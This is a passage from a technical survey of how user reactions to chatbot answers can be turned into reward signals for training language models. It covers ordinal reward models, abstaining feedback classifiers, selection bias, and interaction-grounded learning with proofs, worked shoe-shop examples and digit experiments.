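Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that that opinion can be worst where the user has something to add. They inserted four types of error into good answers to 500 difficult questions, then had language models revise the damaged answers with and without a simulated user's comment. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without it. The smaller model fixed 77.9% with the comment and 42.7% without it.

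They then took the cases where only the revision made with the comment had fixed the error, and had a stronger model pick the better revision. It picked the corrected one in 80.9% of the smaller model's cases but only 54.6% of the larger model's. On real conversations the figures were 54% and 34%, but these are less certain because the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators. A feedback model that put its own assessment of the answer ahead of the user's comment would therefore reject many correct comments.

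The opposite problem arises when a user's feedback is right for them but not for others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a model to sort real feedback by whether it should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and the model put only 47.9% in that category. If a reward model is trained on the rest without information about the user, the vegan's complaint counts against a good recipe. Including the user's history in the context would help, but would leave far fewer conversations per context.

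Finding the feedback in a long conversation is also difficult. Liu and colleagues gave whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and compared its labels with their own. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain some. On short excerpts that always ended in feedback, it found 69% of the feedback messages. Newer models probably do better, but a designer should measure how well they do on whole conversations.

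### An ordered scale of satisfaction

The scale determines how much of the difference between "perfect" and "fine" is preserved. Peng and colleagues used five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral or ambiguous, positive engagement, and explicit satisfaction. Clear praise made up only about 1% of follow-ups, too little to train a reward model, so they looked for more positive examples in two ways.

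They added the level for positive engagement, which covers users who build on an answer with evident interest. They also relabelled some neutral messages as positive if the user had praised an answer on a similar topic within two turns. This relabelling added about 12,310 examples to the positive set, an increase of 29%. The evidence for it is thin, since they checked only 20 cases by hand and found that 90% fitted the idea. They then dropped the remaining neutral messages, which left four levels.

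Those labels have an order but no natural spacing. A rejection is worse than a correction, but nobody knows by how much. Peng and colleagues therefore trained the reward model by *ordinal regression*, which turns one four-level label into three yes-or-no questions. Number the levels from 1 for rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction. For each $k$ from 1 to 3, the model estimates $p_k$, the probability that the label $y$ is above $k$, from the conversation so far, the question and the answer. The loss for one example is

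$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} \Big[\mathbb{1}(y > k)\log p_k + \big(1 - \mathbb{1}(y > k)\big)\log(1 - p_k)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}(y>k)$ is 1 if the label is above $k$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that for one answer about the shoe the model gives $p_1 = 0.9$, $p_2 = 0.6$ and $p_3 = 0.1$. If the shopper's reaction was positive engagement, level 3, the loss is

$$-\log 0.9 - \log 0.6 - \log 0.9 = 0.72$$

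The loss is 1.13 if the reaction was a correction (level 2) and 3.32 if it was a rejection. Predictions that miss by more levels have a higher loss, which an ordinary classifier with four unrelated categories would not ensure.

After training, the model's score is

$$R = 1 + p_1 + p_2 + p_3 = 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6$$

This score is the expected level. It treats the levels as evenly spaced because it adds the same amount for each one, although the training makes no assumption about spacing.

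The score has a natural top and bottom, unlike scores learned from comparisons, but it can exceed the true reward. The score of 2.6 becomes 0.53 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the answer failed, its true reward is 0, so the constructed reward is too high. This happens for every failed answer unless the model gives rejection a probability of 1.

The score ranks answers well. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where a wrong answer may be longer or better presented than the right one, the larger of two models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7%, against 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. It was also slightly ahead on a test of factual correctness, but it trailed on JudgeBench and on RewardBench, a more general test, where it scored 86.0% against 95.1% for the best of the others. Training on users' reactions seems to make a model's scores depend less on style, perhaps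 because people complain about long wrong answers when they have to use them.

Models also performed better when they were trained on the same amount of feedback from ten times as many users.

The score margin between two answers also predicted well how often the model picked the better one. After a simple rescaling, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 2.76 percentage points on average, compared with 8.81 for one conventional model. This calibration concerns choices between two answers, so it doesn't show that an answer with a score of 0.53 succeeds 53% of the time.

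### Complaints about correct refusals

Because users often complain about correct refusals, Peng and colleagues checked negative labels separately. A language model judged from the question and answer whether the assistant had refused and whether the request was harmful. Its instructions didn't include the user's reaction, so the correction added a safety rule that more feedback would not have supplied.

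Without the roughly 572 corrections from this check, the smaller reward model scored the proper refusal above the harmful answer only 28.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had learned to score the harmful answer higher.

Just 0.3% of the data could probably do this because refusals are rare. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 1% of the responses they sampled from WildChat. At that rate, the 186,000 training answers would include fewer than 1,860 refusals, and the 572 corrected ones would make up at least 30% of the training examples involving refusals. This is only a rough estimate, since the two teams filtered the conversations differently. Still, it suggests that the error rate across a whole dataset is a poor measure of safety, because a feedback model can be right 99.7% of the time and still be wrong about a large share of one kind of answer.

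The corrections lowered accuracy on harmless requests, but the average of the two tests was still higher: 81.2% with them and 62.8% without them.

### Declining to judge

Most users say nothing about an answer, so a feedback model needs a way to handle silence. The simplest method counts silence as failure, but this mislabels answers that users liked, as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) explains with the example of users copying an answer. A user must both approve of the answer and act on that approval for a copy to occur. Suppose users approve of 60 answers in 100 and copy one in ten of those. They then copy 6 answers and leave 94 uncopied, but they approved of 54 of those 94, or 57%.

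Scoring silence as 0 can't overestimate the true reward, which is never below 0. But it can rank a good answer below a bad one. A shopper who gets a short, correct reply may leave at once to buy the shoe, while one who gets a friendly, useless reply stays to say thank you.

Kongsilp instead allowed the feedback model to abstain. The model, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, gives one of five outputs: 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for an answer that missed one part of the request (as in "I said size 9"), 0 for wrong, and "null" for unclear. Kongsilp deliberately left out values between 20 and 80 so that a lukewarm reaction can't produce a middling reward. The model also gives a null when its probability for its chosen output is below a threshold.

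Kongsilp built three versions of this reader, each to fix a weakness in the one before. The table shows how they performed on reactions they had not seen in training. Each column uses that version's own test data and labels, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

| | First reader | Second reader | Third reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 45,514 | 47,800 | 44,746 |
| Source of the labels | Mostly Peng and colleagues' satisfaction levels | A larger model, Qwen3-32B | The same larger model, answering two questions |
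| Confidence threshold | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 for a clear verdict, then 0.70 for the score |
| How often it gave a verdict | On 66% of reactions | On 30% of reactions | Kept 44% of the approvals in the labels |
| Verdicts on the same side as the label | 94% | 92% | 95% |
| False acceptances, judged by the labels | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3%, counting unclear reactions too |

The first reader scored polite messages about failures too high. It gave "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" a score of 100, with a confidence above 0.9. Its training data had few examples of people being polite about a failure.

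For the second reader, Kongsilp collected about 111,000 reactions from six public datasets. The larger model, the *teacher*, wrote another 4,728 difficult ones, including sarcasm and polite disappointment, and labelled them all. It had access to the assistant's answer, which the small reader, its *student*, did not. The student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities, so it learned how uncertain the teacher's labels were as well as the labels themselves. Kongsilp then set the threshold as low as possible while keeping false acceptances to 3% or less.

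That figure depended on the kind of task. In nine further builds, each trained without one kind of task, the reader accepted between 0.5% and 8.1% of the negative reactions to the missing kind. The rate was highest for booking and ordering, the kind closest to shopping. The second reader also still scored only how good the answer was, and thanks for a failed effort contain no complaint that would lower the score.

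Unlike the first two, the third reader starts by checking whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It counts thanks for trying, sarcasm, hedging, settling for something and moving on without comment as unclear. It scores the reaction only if it is at least 0.80 confident that the verdict is clear.

Kongsilp compared the second and third readers on 2,622 reactions from simulated shoppers. The second reader misclassified 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, while the third misclassified 1.0%. But the third recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, such as "ok, that works", compared with 70% for the second.

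The improvement may be smaller with other users, because the test was not independent of the third reader's design. Kongsilp designed that reader after seeing the second one fail with these same simulated shoppers, and its labelling guide includes an example almost identical to one of the shoppers' messages. However, none of the readers trained on shopping conversations.

The 3% target is also limited as a basis for any guarantee because it measures disagreement with the teacher, not whether the answers succeeded. The teacher misread about half of the politely unhappy reactions and half of the sarcastic ones as approval, even though it had written them. It also misread 16% of the warm thanks for a failed attempt.

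If the student copies the teacher's 16 mistakes on 100 thank-yous of that last kind and accepts 3% of the other 84, it accepts between 18 and 19 failures, but its error rate under the target is still 3%. The confidence thresholds may remove many of these failures, but the 3% figure doesn't measure how many. A bound on the true reward would need an error rate measured against true outcomes.

### From verdicts to a reward

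The usual next step is to train a reward model on the feedback model's labels. Peng and colleagues did this, then used the reward model to improve Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 20,000 prompts, the language model wrote eight answers, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and training made the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. When the answers came from a fixed batch written before training, the average rose only to 58.6, so the reward model was more useful when it scored answers from the current version of the language model.

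Wang and colleagues skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the votes. A vote applies only to the answer the user saw, but the system can learn from it immediately. Their feedback model also looks for corrections, such as "you should have checked the file first", and rewrites them as short hints. The policy then learns to answer as it would have if given the hint. With simulated users who had fixed style preferences, combining votes and hints took about 10 conversations to satisfy them consistently, compared with 14 for votes alone and 30 for hints alone. Those users could tell from the text whether the assistant had met their preferences, so the test doesn't cover the harder case of a user who can't check the answer.

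Kongsilp used the verdicts as a filter. Approved attempts became training examples, with those scored 80 given half weight, and the system ignored null verdicts. This makes false acceptances especially harmful, and some agents stopped completing purchases after learning from a few thank-yous misread as approval.

It is also possible to do without a feedback model. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the language model compares its own probabilities before and after it sees the user's follow-up. For the $i$-th word or word fragment of the answer, $a_i$, the signal is

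$$\log \pi(a_i \mid x, y, a_{<i}) - \log \pi(a_i \mid x, a_{<i})$$

where $y$ is the follow-up and $a_{<i}$ is the answer up to that point. Suppose the assistant begins a long explanation and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." If the first word of the explanation had a probability of 0.5 before the complaint and 0.1 after it, its signal is $\log(0.1/0.5) = -1.6$, and training makes that word less likely. This keeps more of the content of the complaint than a single score would. But the result is a comparison between two probabilities, with no fixed scale, so it can't be checked against a true reward of 0 or 1.

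Any system that trains a reward model on verdicts and drops the unclear reactions faces a further difficulty. The reward model learns how often people approve *when they react clearly*. Suppose an answer succeeds half the time, and that 10% of satisfied shoppers and 40% of dissatisfied ones give a clear verdict. Even if the feedback model reads every verdict correctly, the share of approvals will be

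$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.2$$

when the true average reward is 0.5. If satisfied shoppers are the more talkative ones, with the same two rates reversed, the share is 0.8 and the constructed reward is too high. More conversations won't correct either figure, because the error comes from who chooses to react.

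## Building a reward from unlabelled text that cannot exceed the true one

Zhang and colleagues built their 2024 lower bound on the true reward by training a model to predict which answer the assistant had sent, given the question and the reaction. They didn't need to label any reactions, because the system's log records every answer.

The idea comes from Maghakian and colleagues, who called it inverse kinematics, after the robotics term for working out a robot's movement from its final position. The method has three steps.

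1. Answer a batch of questions at random, and store each question, answer and reaction.
2. Train a model to estimate, from the question and the reaction, the probability that the assistant sent each of the candidate answers.
3. In any conversation, take the probability for the answer that the assistant really sent, and convert it into a reward between 0 and 1. A high probability gives 1 and a low one gives 0.

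### Why praise identifies the answer

In the shoe shop, one of the five possible answers is right. Someone who hasn't read the shopper's reaction has a 0.2 probability of guessing which answer the assistant sent. If the shopper wrote "thanks, that works", the assistant must have sent the right answer, so the probability rises to 1. A complaint rules out the right answer but leaves four others, so the probability rises only to 0.25.

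The guesser doesn't need to understand the words. If shoppers write "zan" after answer 3 and "pol" after the other four, the guesser can learn from the log alone that "zan" only follows answer 3, while "pol" could follow any of four answers. A conversation with "zan" therefore gets a reward of 1. Rarity alone doesn't make a word a sign of success. If one shopper in a thousand writes "lol", whichever answer they received, the word doesn't help with the guess and gets no reward.

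As with E2G, this method requires most random answers to be wrong. If four of the five answers were right, a complaint would identify the one wrong answer with certainty, and the method would reward that answer.

Xie and colleagues' 2022 method learns a separate decoder for each answer. In the published version of *Provably Efficient Interaction-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, Zhang and colleagues explain that they could not do the same for each context because there may be infinitely many. A single guesser can serve all contexts because it takes the context as an input.

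### What the proof assumes

The proof needs more precise versions of two requirements, consistent communication and rare rewards, which Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* also describes informally. Here $f_a$ is the average true reward of answer $a$ to the current question, and $K$ is the number of candidate answers.

**Independence** is Maghakian and colleagues' assumption that $y \perp a \mid x, r$. Under it, the reaction can help identify the answer only by showing whether the answer succeeded.

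**Full revelation** means that the question and the reaction together determine the true reward, which is 0 or 1. A shopper may use "fine" for success or for failure, but not for both in response to the same question. The same condition applies to silence, which counts as a reaction. The assumption fails when shoppers write "perfect, thank you" whether the stock figure is right or outdated.

**Few good answers.** The average rewards of the $K$ answers add up to at most a number $\alpha$, which is below $K/2$:

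$$\sum_{a=1}^{K} f_a \le \alpha < \frac{K}{2}$$

**One answer that is good enough.** The best answer has an average reward of at least $\theta$, where

$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{K-\alpha}$$

The limits $\alpha$ and $\theta$ must hold for every question, and the designer has to choose them without seeing any true rewards.

The minimum $\theta$ is needed because rare success isn't enough on its own. Suppose four answers succeed 25% of the time and the fifth 10%. The total is 1.1, well below 2.5. After praise, each of the four has a probability of only $0.25/1.1 = 0.227$, while after a complaint the fifth has a probability of $0.9/3.9 = 0.231$. The worst answer is therefore slightly more probable after a complaint than any of the best answers is after praise, so no cut-off on the probability can separate success from failure.

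If every answer either always succeeds or always fails, the two limits reduce to the single condition that fewer than half of the answers are right. The number of right answers still matters a great deal. The gap between the last two columns of the table below is the method's margin for error.

| Candidate answers | Right answers | Probability of each right answer after praise | Probability of each wrong answer after a complaint |
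|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

### The action posterior

The *action posterior* is the probability that the assistant sent a particular answer, given the question and the reaction. Suppose that answer 1 solves the problem for 80% of the shoppers who ask a certain question, answer 2 solves it for 30%, and the other three answers never solve it. (Some shoppers are happy with either answer 1 or answer 2, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.) If the assistant picks one of the five answers at random each time, it sends each answer about 200 times over 1,000 such questions.

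| | Times sent | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Answer 2 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Answers 3, 4 and 5, each | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| All five | 1,000 | 220 | 780 |

Answer 1 accounts for 160 of the 220 successes, so its posterior after praise is $160/220 = 0.727$. Its posterior after a complaint is $40/780 = 0.051$.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in general. For any way of choosing answers,

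$$P(a \mid x,y) = \frac{P(a \mid x)\,P(y \mid x,a)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

By the independence assumption, an answer affects the reaction only through its chance of success:

$$P(y \mid x,a) = f_a\,P(y \mid x, r{=}1) + (1-f_a)\,P(y \mid x, r{=}0)$$

A second use of Bayes' rule turns each probability on the right around, for example

$$P(y \mid x, r{=}1) = \frac{P(r{=}1 \mid x,y)\,P(y \mid x)}{P(r{=}1 \mid x)}$$

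Let $S$ be the sum of the $f_a$. When the assistant answers at random, each answer has a probability of $1/K$, success has a probability of $S/K$ and failure has a probability of $(K-S)/K$. After substitution, $P(y \mid x)$ and the factors of $K$ cancel, which leaves

$$P(a \mid x,y) = P(r{=}1 \mid x,y)\,\frac{f_a}{S} + P(r{=}0 \mid x,y)\,\frac{1-f_a}{K-S}$$

Full revelation makes one of the two probabilities on the right 1 and the other 0. The posterior, written $h_a$, is therefore

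$$h_a = \begin{cases} \dfrac{f_a}{S} & \text{if the answer succeeded} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-f_a}{K-S} & \text{if it failed} \end{cases}$$

Without full revelation, the posterior would be a mixture of the two.

This formula has the symmetry problem, because the posterior stays the same if we replace every $f_a$ by $1-f_a$ and swap success with failure. The guesser can therefore learn the posterior without finding out which reactions are praise. The limit $\alpha$ later determines which they are, because the swapped reading has a total of $K-S$, which is more than $K/2$.

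### A threshold that never overestimates

Zhang and colleagues first consider a *step*, which gives a reward of 1 if the posterior of the answer sent is at least $\theta/\alpha$, and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat r = \mathbb{1}\!\left\{h_a \ge \frac{\theta}{\alpha}\right\}$$

To prove that this is a lower bound, take success and failure separately. If the answer succeeded, the true reward is 1 and the step cannot exceed it. If the answer failed, then

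$$h_a = \frac{1-f_a}{K-S} \le \frac{1}{K-\alpha} < \frac{\theta}{\alpha}$$

The first inequality holds because $f_a$ is at least 0 and $S$ is at most $\alpha$. The second is the condition on $\theta$, rearranged. The posterior is therefore below the threshold and the step gives 0, which is the true reward. The bound holds for every answer in every conversation.

For the best answer, the step equals the true reward. After a failure both are 0, as for any answer. After a success,

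$$h_a = \frac{f_a}{S} \ge \frac{\theta}{\alpha}$$

because the best answer has $f_a \ge \theta$ and the total is at most $\alpha$. The step then gives 1, so the bound is tight for the best answer, again case by case.

In the example, the closest limits are $\alpha = 1.1$ and $\theta = 0.8$. They satisfy the conditions, since 1.1 is below 2.5 and 0.8 is above $1.1/3.9 = 0.282$. The threshold is $0.8/1.1 = 0.727$.

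| | Average true reward | Posterior after praise | Posterior after a complaint | Average constructed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.8 | 0.727 | 0.051 | 0.8 |
| Answer 2 | 0.3 | 0.273 | 0.179 | 0 |
| Answers 3, 4 and 5, each | 0 | 0 | 0.256 | 0 |

Answer 1 gets a reward of 1 whenever it succeeds, which is 80% of the time. Answer 2 gets 0 even when the shopper is delighted with it, because its posterior after praise is 0.273, which is far below the threshold and barely above the 0.256 of a useless answer after a complaint. The constructed reward therefore doesn't measure how good answer 2 is, but it can still lead a system to the best answer, because no other answer can have a higher constructed average than answer 1.

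Maghakian and colleagues had used a simpler threshold, twice the probability of the answer before anyone reads the reaction. With five equally likely answers, that is 0.4. This threshold also never rewards a failure, provided that more than half of random answers fail, and it doesn't require the designer to choose $\alpha$ or $\theta$. But it can miss the best answer. If the average rewards are 0.4, 0.35, 0.35, 0 and 0, the best answer has a posterior of $0.4/1.1 = 0.364$ after praise. The older rule then gives every answer 0, so the system has nothing to learn from. With $\theta = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 1.1$, the newer threshold equals that posterior, and the best answer keeps its reward of 0.4.

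### Learning the posterior

In practice the designer doesn't know the posterior and has to estimate it from the random answers. The guesser produces a forecast, $h$, which is a list of $K$ probabilities that add up to 1. Write $e_a$ for the list with a 1 for the answer that the assistant sent and a 0 for every other answer. The loss for one conversation is the squared distance between the two:

$$\lVert h(x,y) - e_a \rVert^2$$

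The true posterior has the lowest possible average loss. After praise in the example, forecasting the true posterior, 0.727 for answer 1 and 0.273 for answer 2, gives an average loss of 0.40. Forecasting answer 1 with certainty gives 0.55, because that forecast is completely wrong 27% of the time, and assigning 0.2 to each of the five answers gives 0.80.

In the theory, the designer starts with a set of candidate functions for the average rewards and a set of candidate decoders for the reactions. The formula above turns each pair of candidates into a possible posterior, and training selects the pair with the lowest loss. The guarantee requires the true reward function and the true decoder to be among the candidates, which nobody can check directly. For text, Zhang and colleagues instead had a language model read the question, a candidate answer and the reaction, and judge whether the reaction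 was consistent with that answer.

Random answering is expensive if the shop already has a good assistant. Maghakian and colleagues reduced this cost by reusing conversations from an existing policy, in which good answers are more common than bad ones. They gave each conversation the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{K\,P(a \mid x)}$$

where $P(a \mid x)$ is the probability with which the existing policy sent that answer. If the shop sends one answer 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time, a conversation with the common answer counts as a third of a conversation and one with a rare answer counts as two. The weighted data then resemble data from random answering. An answer that the existing policy never sends has no conversations to weight, so the log must contain some of each.

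### From a step to a ramp

In the example, the best answer's posterior after praise is 0.727, exactly on the threshold. The posterior always equals the threshold when the designer chooses the closest valid limits for a question. If the guesser estimates 0.70 instead, the step gives 0 instead of 1. If small errors are as likely to be too low as too high, the best answer loses about half of its reward, and more precise estimates don't help until they are perfect.

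Zhang and colleagues replaced the step with a *ramp*, $G$, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Its width is half of the gap between the threshold and the highest posterior that a failed answer can have:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\theta}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{K-\alpha}\right)$$

The ramp starts at $\beta = \theta/\alpha - \sigma$ and reaches 1 at the old threshold. For a posterior $v$,

$$G(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & v < \beta \\[0.5ex] \dfrac{v-\beta}{\sigma} & \beta \le v < \beta + \sigma \\[1.5ex] 1 & v \ge \beta + \sigma \end{cases}$$

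In the example,

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{2}(0.727 - 0.256) = 0.235$$

so the ramp starts at $0.727 - 0.235 = 0.492$ and ends at 0.727.

Both proofs still work with the true posterior. A failed answer has a posterior of at most $1/(K-\alpha)$, which is below the start of the ramp, so its constructed reward is 0. A successful answer gets at most 1. The best answer gets exactly 1 when it succeeds, because its posterior is then at or beyond the end of the ramp. In the example, the average constructed reward is still 0.8 for answer 1 and 0 for the rest.

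With an estimated posterior, an error of size $\varepsilon$ changes the ramp's output by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$. Mathematicians call a function with such a limit *Lipschitz*. If the guesser estimates 0.70 for a success of answer 1, the reward is

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.492}{0.235} = 0.88$$

which is a loss of 0.12 instead of the whole reward.

### How much error the bound survives

Because the ramp's width is half of the gap, its start is also a distance $\sigma$ above the highest possible posterior of a failed answer:

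$$\beta = \frac{\theta}{\alpha} - \sigma = \frac{1}{K-\alpha} + \sigma$$

In the example, $0.256 + 0.235$ is again about 0.492. If the guesser's error on a failed answer is less than $\sigma$, the estimate stays below the ramp and the reward is 0. On a successful answer, the true reward is already 1, so no error can push the constructed reward above it. The constructed reward can therefore exceed the true one only if the answer failed and the guesser overestimated its posterior by more than $\sigma$.

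The step is even safer in this respect. Its threshold is $2\sigma$ above the highest posterior of a failed answer, so it can withstand errors of up to 0.471 in the example. The ramp never gives a lower reward than the step for the same estimate. With the ramp, the best answer keeps most of its reward, but the safety margin is half as large.

| What happened | True posterior | Estimate | True reward | Step | Ramp |
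|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 succeeded | 0.727 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Answer 1 succeeded | 0.727 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Answer 3 failed | 0.256 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 3 failed | 0.256 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |

Only the last row contains an overestimate, and only the ramp makes it.

Keeping the step and moving it down to 0.492 would work better than the ramp for the best answer, since it would give 0 to every failure and 1 to every success for any error smaller than $\sigma$. For other answers, though, the step can be much more sensitive to small errors. Suppose the average rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0, 0 and 0, with $\alpha = 1.6$ and $\theta = 0.9$. The ramp then runs from 0.428 to 0.563, and the posterior of answer 2 after praise is 0.438. With a step at 0.428, an error of just over 0.01 could change answer 2's average constructed reward from 0.7 to 0, while the same error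 changes it by about 0.05 with the ramp. Neither overestimates the answer here, but the ramp gives a reward model trained on the constructed rewards a much steadier target.

The margin also depends on the limits the designer chooses. In the first example, a cautious designer might choose $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\theta = 0.6$ instead of 1.1 and 0.8. These limits are valid, but the threshold falls to 0.4 and the highest posterior they allow for a failure rises to 0.286, so $\sigma$ shrinks from 0.235 to 0.057. Looser limits are more likely to hold for every question, but they require a more accurate guesser.

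### From single conversations to averages

No training method can promise an error below $\sigma$ in every conversation. Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on the average error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, after $N$ random answers,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat h - h \rVert^2 \le C\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)}{N}$$

where $\hat h$ is the learned posterior, $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate posteriors and $C$ is a constant. Four times as many random answers halve the typical error.

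We can convert this into a statement about overestimates. If the root-mean-square error is $\varepsilon$, then by Chebyshev's inequality the error can reach $\sigma$ in at most a share $(\varepsilon/\sigma)^2$ of conversations. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ in the example, that is

$$\left(\frac{0.05}{0.235}\right)^2 = 0.045$$

The constructed reward is therefore at or below the true one in at least 95.5% of conversations. The average overestimate is at most 0.045, since no single overestimate can be larger than 1. This limit is pessimistic because it counts every large error as an upward error on a failed answer.

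These figures are for random answers, but a trained assistant may tend to send the answers on which the guesser is wrong. Random answering sends each of the five answers a fifth of the time, so the mean squared error on any one of them can be up to five times the average. For an assistant that always gives the same answer to a given question, the limit on the share of overestimates rises from 4.5% to about 23%. This limit falls in proportion to $1/N$ with more data, but a shop with many candidate answers needs correspondingly more data.

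### Questions on which all answers are equally good

If all five candidates are versions of "I don't know", or all five succeed equally often, no answer is best and the posterior is 0.2 for each one after any reaction. The ramp starts above 0.2, so every answer gets a reward of 0. This is still a lower bound, and it doesn't hurt an assistant that answers only once, since all its choices are equally good. In a conversation of several turns, however, the assistant may have to decide whether to steer towards or away from such a situation, and for that it needs the situation's true value.

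In 2026 Zhang and colleagues therefore added a test for this case. They proved that on any question that meets the conditions on $\alpha$ and $\theta$, at least one answer's posterior differs from $1/K$ by at least

$$\kappa = \frac{K\theta - \alpha}{K(K-\alpha)}$$

which is 0.149 in the first example. If no answer's estimated posterior differs from $1/K$ by more than $\kappa/2$, their method gives a fixed reward $c$, the average success rate in such situations. If the largest difference is at least $\kappa$, it uses the ramp, and in between it blends the two.

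The designer must supply $c$, because the reactions don't reveal it. When every answer succeeds equally often, the guesser's posterior is flat whether that rate is 10% or 90%. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting $c$ to 0 for answers like "I don't know".

A positive $c$ weakens the guarantee. On these questions the constructed reward equals the true one only on average: if $c = 0.2$, a failed answer gets 0.2. The blending also removes the safety margin on ordinary questions. In the first example, the posteriors after a complaint differ from 0.2 by at most 0.149, exactly $\kappa$, so any error that brings the largest difference closer to zero mixes in some of $c$. With $c = 0.2$, reducing that difference by 0.01 gives a failed answer a reward of

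$$\frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 0.01}{0.149} = 0.027$$

The overestimate is small, but with the ramp alone, or with $c = 0$, it would not occur at all.

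## Running the method, and what its tests showed

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues proposed two algorithms that use the constructed reward to choose answers. Both begin by answering at random to train the guesser. One then keeps its policy fixed, while the other continues learning. Both have a proven regret bound that grows as $T^{2/3}$.

### Explore, then commit

1. Answer $2N$ questions at random.
2. Train the guesser on the first $N$ conversations.
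3. Use the guesser and the ramp to give each of the other $N$ conversations a constructed reward.
4. Find the policy with the highest total constructed reward on those $N$ conversations, and follow it for all remaining questions.

In step 4 the system scores policies it has never run by adding up the constructed rewards from the conversations in which the random answer matched the one the policy would have sent. With five candidate answers, about one conversation in five matches, so 5,000 random answers give about 1,000 useful conversations for each policy.

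The designer has to decide how long to answer at random. Each random answer costs at most 1, and a longer random phase makes the chosen policy better. Up to a constant factor on the second term, the total regret is at most

$$2N + \frac{TK}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{H}|T)}{N}}$$

The first term rises with $N$ and the second falls. They balance when $N$ grows as $T^{2/3}$, and the regret is then at most proportional to

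$$\left(\frac{KT}{\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\log^{1/3}(|\mathcal{H}|T)$$

Ignoring the logarithm, total regret grows fourfold when the number of questions grows eightfold, so the average regret per question halves. E2G has the same rate under the strictest independence assumption.

The regret bound also depends on $\sigma$, the width of the ramp. In the earlier example, the cautious designer's looser limits shrank $\sigma$ from 0.235 to 0.057, which makes the bound about 2.6 times as high.

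### Keep learning while answering

The second algorithm needs only $N$ random answers, all for training the guesser. From then on it also uses a reward model to predict each candidate answer's constructed reward. The assistant usually sends the answer with the highest prediction, $\hat a$, but it sends every other answer $a$ with probability

$$p_a = \frac{1}{K + \gamma\,\big(\hat f(\hat a) - \hat f(a)\big)}$$

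where $\hat f$ is the prediction and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the assistant favours the leader. This rule is called *inverse-gap weighting*, because an answer's probability falls as the gap between its prediction and the leader's grows.

Suppose the predictions for five answers are 0.8, 0.7, 0, 0 and 0, and $\gamma$ is 100. The assistant sends the second answer with probability $1/(5+10) = 0.067$, each of the last three with probability $1/(5+80) = 0.012$, and the first with the remaining probability, 0.90. It therefore keeps testing the second answer, whose prediction is close to the best, and rarely tries the last three. In the digit tests described below, $\gamma$ was $\sqrt{Kt}$ at question $t$, so the assistant experimented less over time.

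After each reaction, the guesser and the ramp produce a constructed reward, and the reward model trains on it. The guesser doesn't change after the random phase.

The regret bound has the same $T^{2/3}$ term as before, plus a term for the reward model's errors. With a finite set of candidate reward functions, that term grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. Continued learning does not improve the theoretical rate, because both algorithms need a long random phase to train the guesser.

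This algorithm also needs one more assumption. The reward model learns the average *constructed* reward, so that function has to be among its candidates as well as the true one. With an exact guesser, the constructed average of answer $a$ is

$$f_a \cdot G\!\left(\frac{f_a}{S}\right)$$

since failures get 0 and successes get the ramp's value. In the earlier example, answers with true averages of 0.3 and 0 both have a constructed average of 0. A simple formula that fits the true rewards well may be unable to reproduce this flat stretch. Zhang and colleagues call the assumption mild, which is reasonable for a large neural network but less so for a small linear model. The first algorithm doesn't need the assumption, because it compares policies directly.

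### The test on digits

Zhang and colleagues ran both algorithms on 60,000 handwritten digits. After a correct guess, the system saw an image of the next digit up, and after a wrong guess, an image of the next digit down. A 4 therefore meant success if the original digit was a 3, and failure if it was a 5. The system had to work out what the feedback meant separately for each digit, which E2G's assumption does not allow for.

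They tried each algorithm with the step and with the ramp, four times each. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Algorithm | Constructed reward | Average true reward during the run | Accuracy on new digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore, then commit | Step | 0.614 (0.012) | 72.6% (1.5) |
| Explore, then commit | Ramp | 0.638 (0.042) | 75.9% (4.9) |
| Keep learning | Step | 0.718 (0.006) | 89.4% (4.0) |
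| Keep learning | Ramp | 0.740 (0.022) | 90.3% (3.7) |

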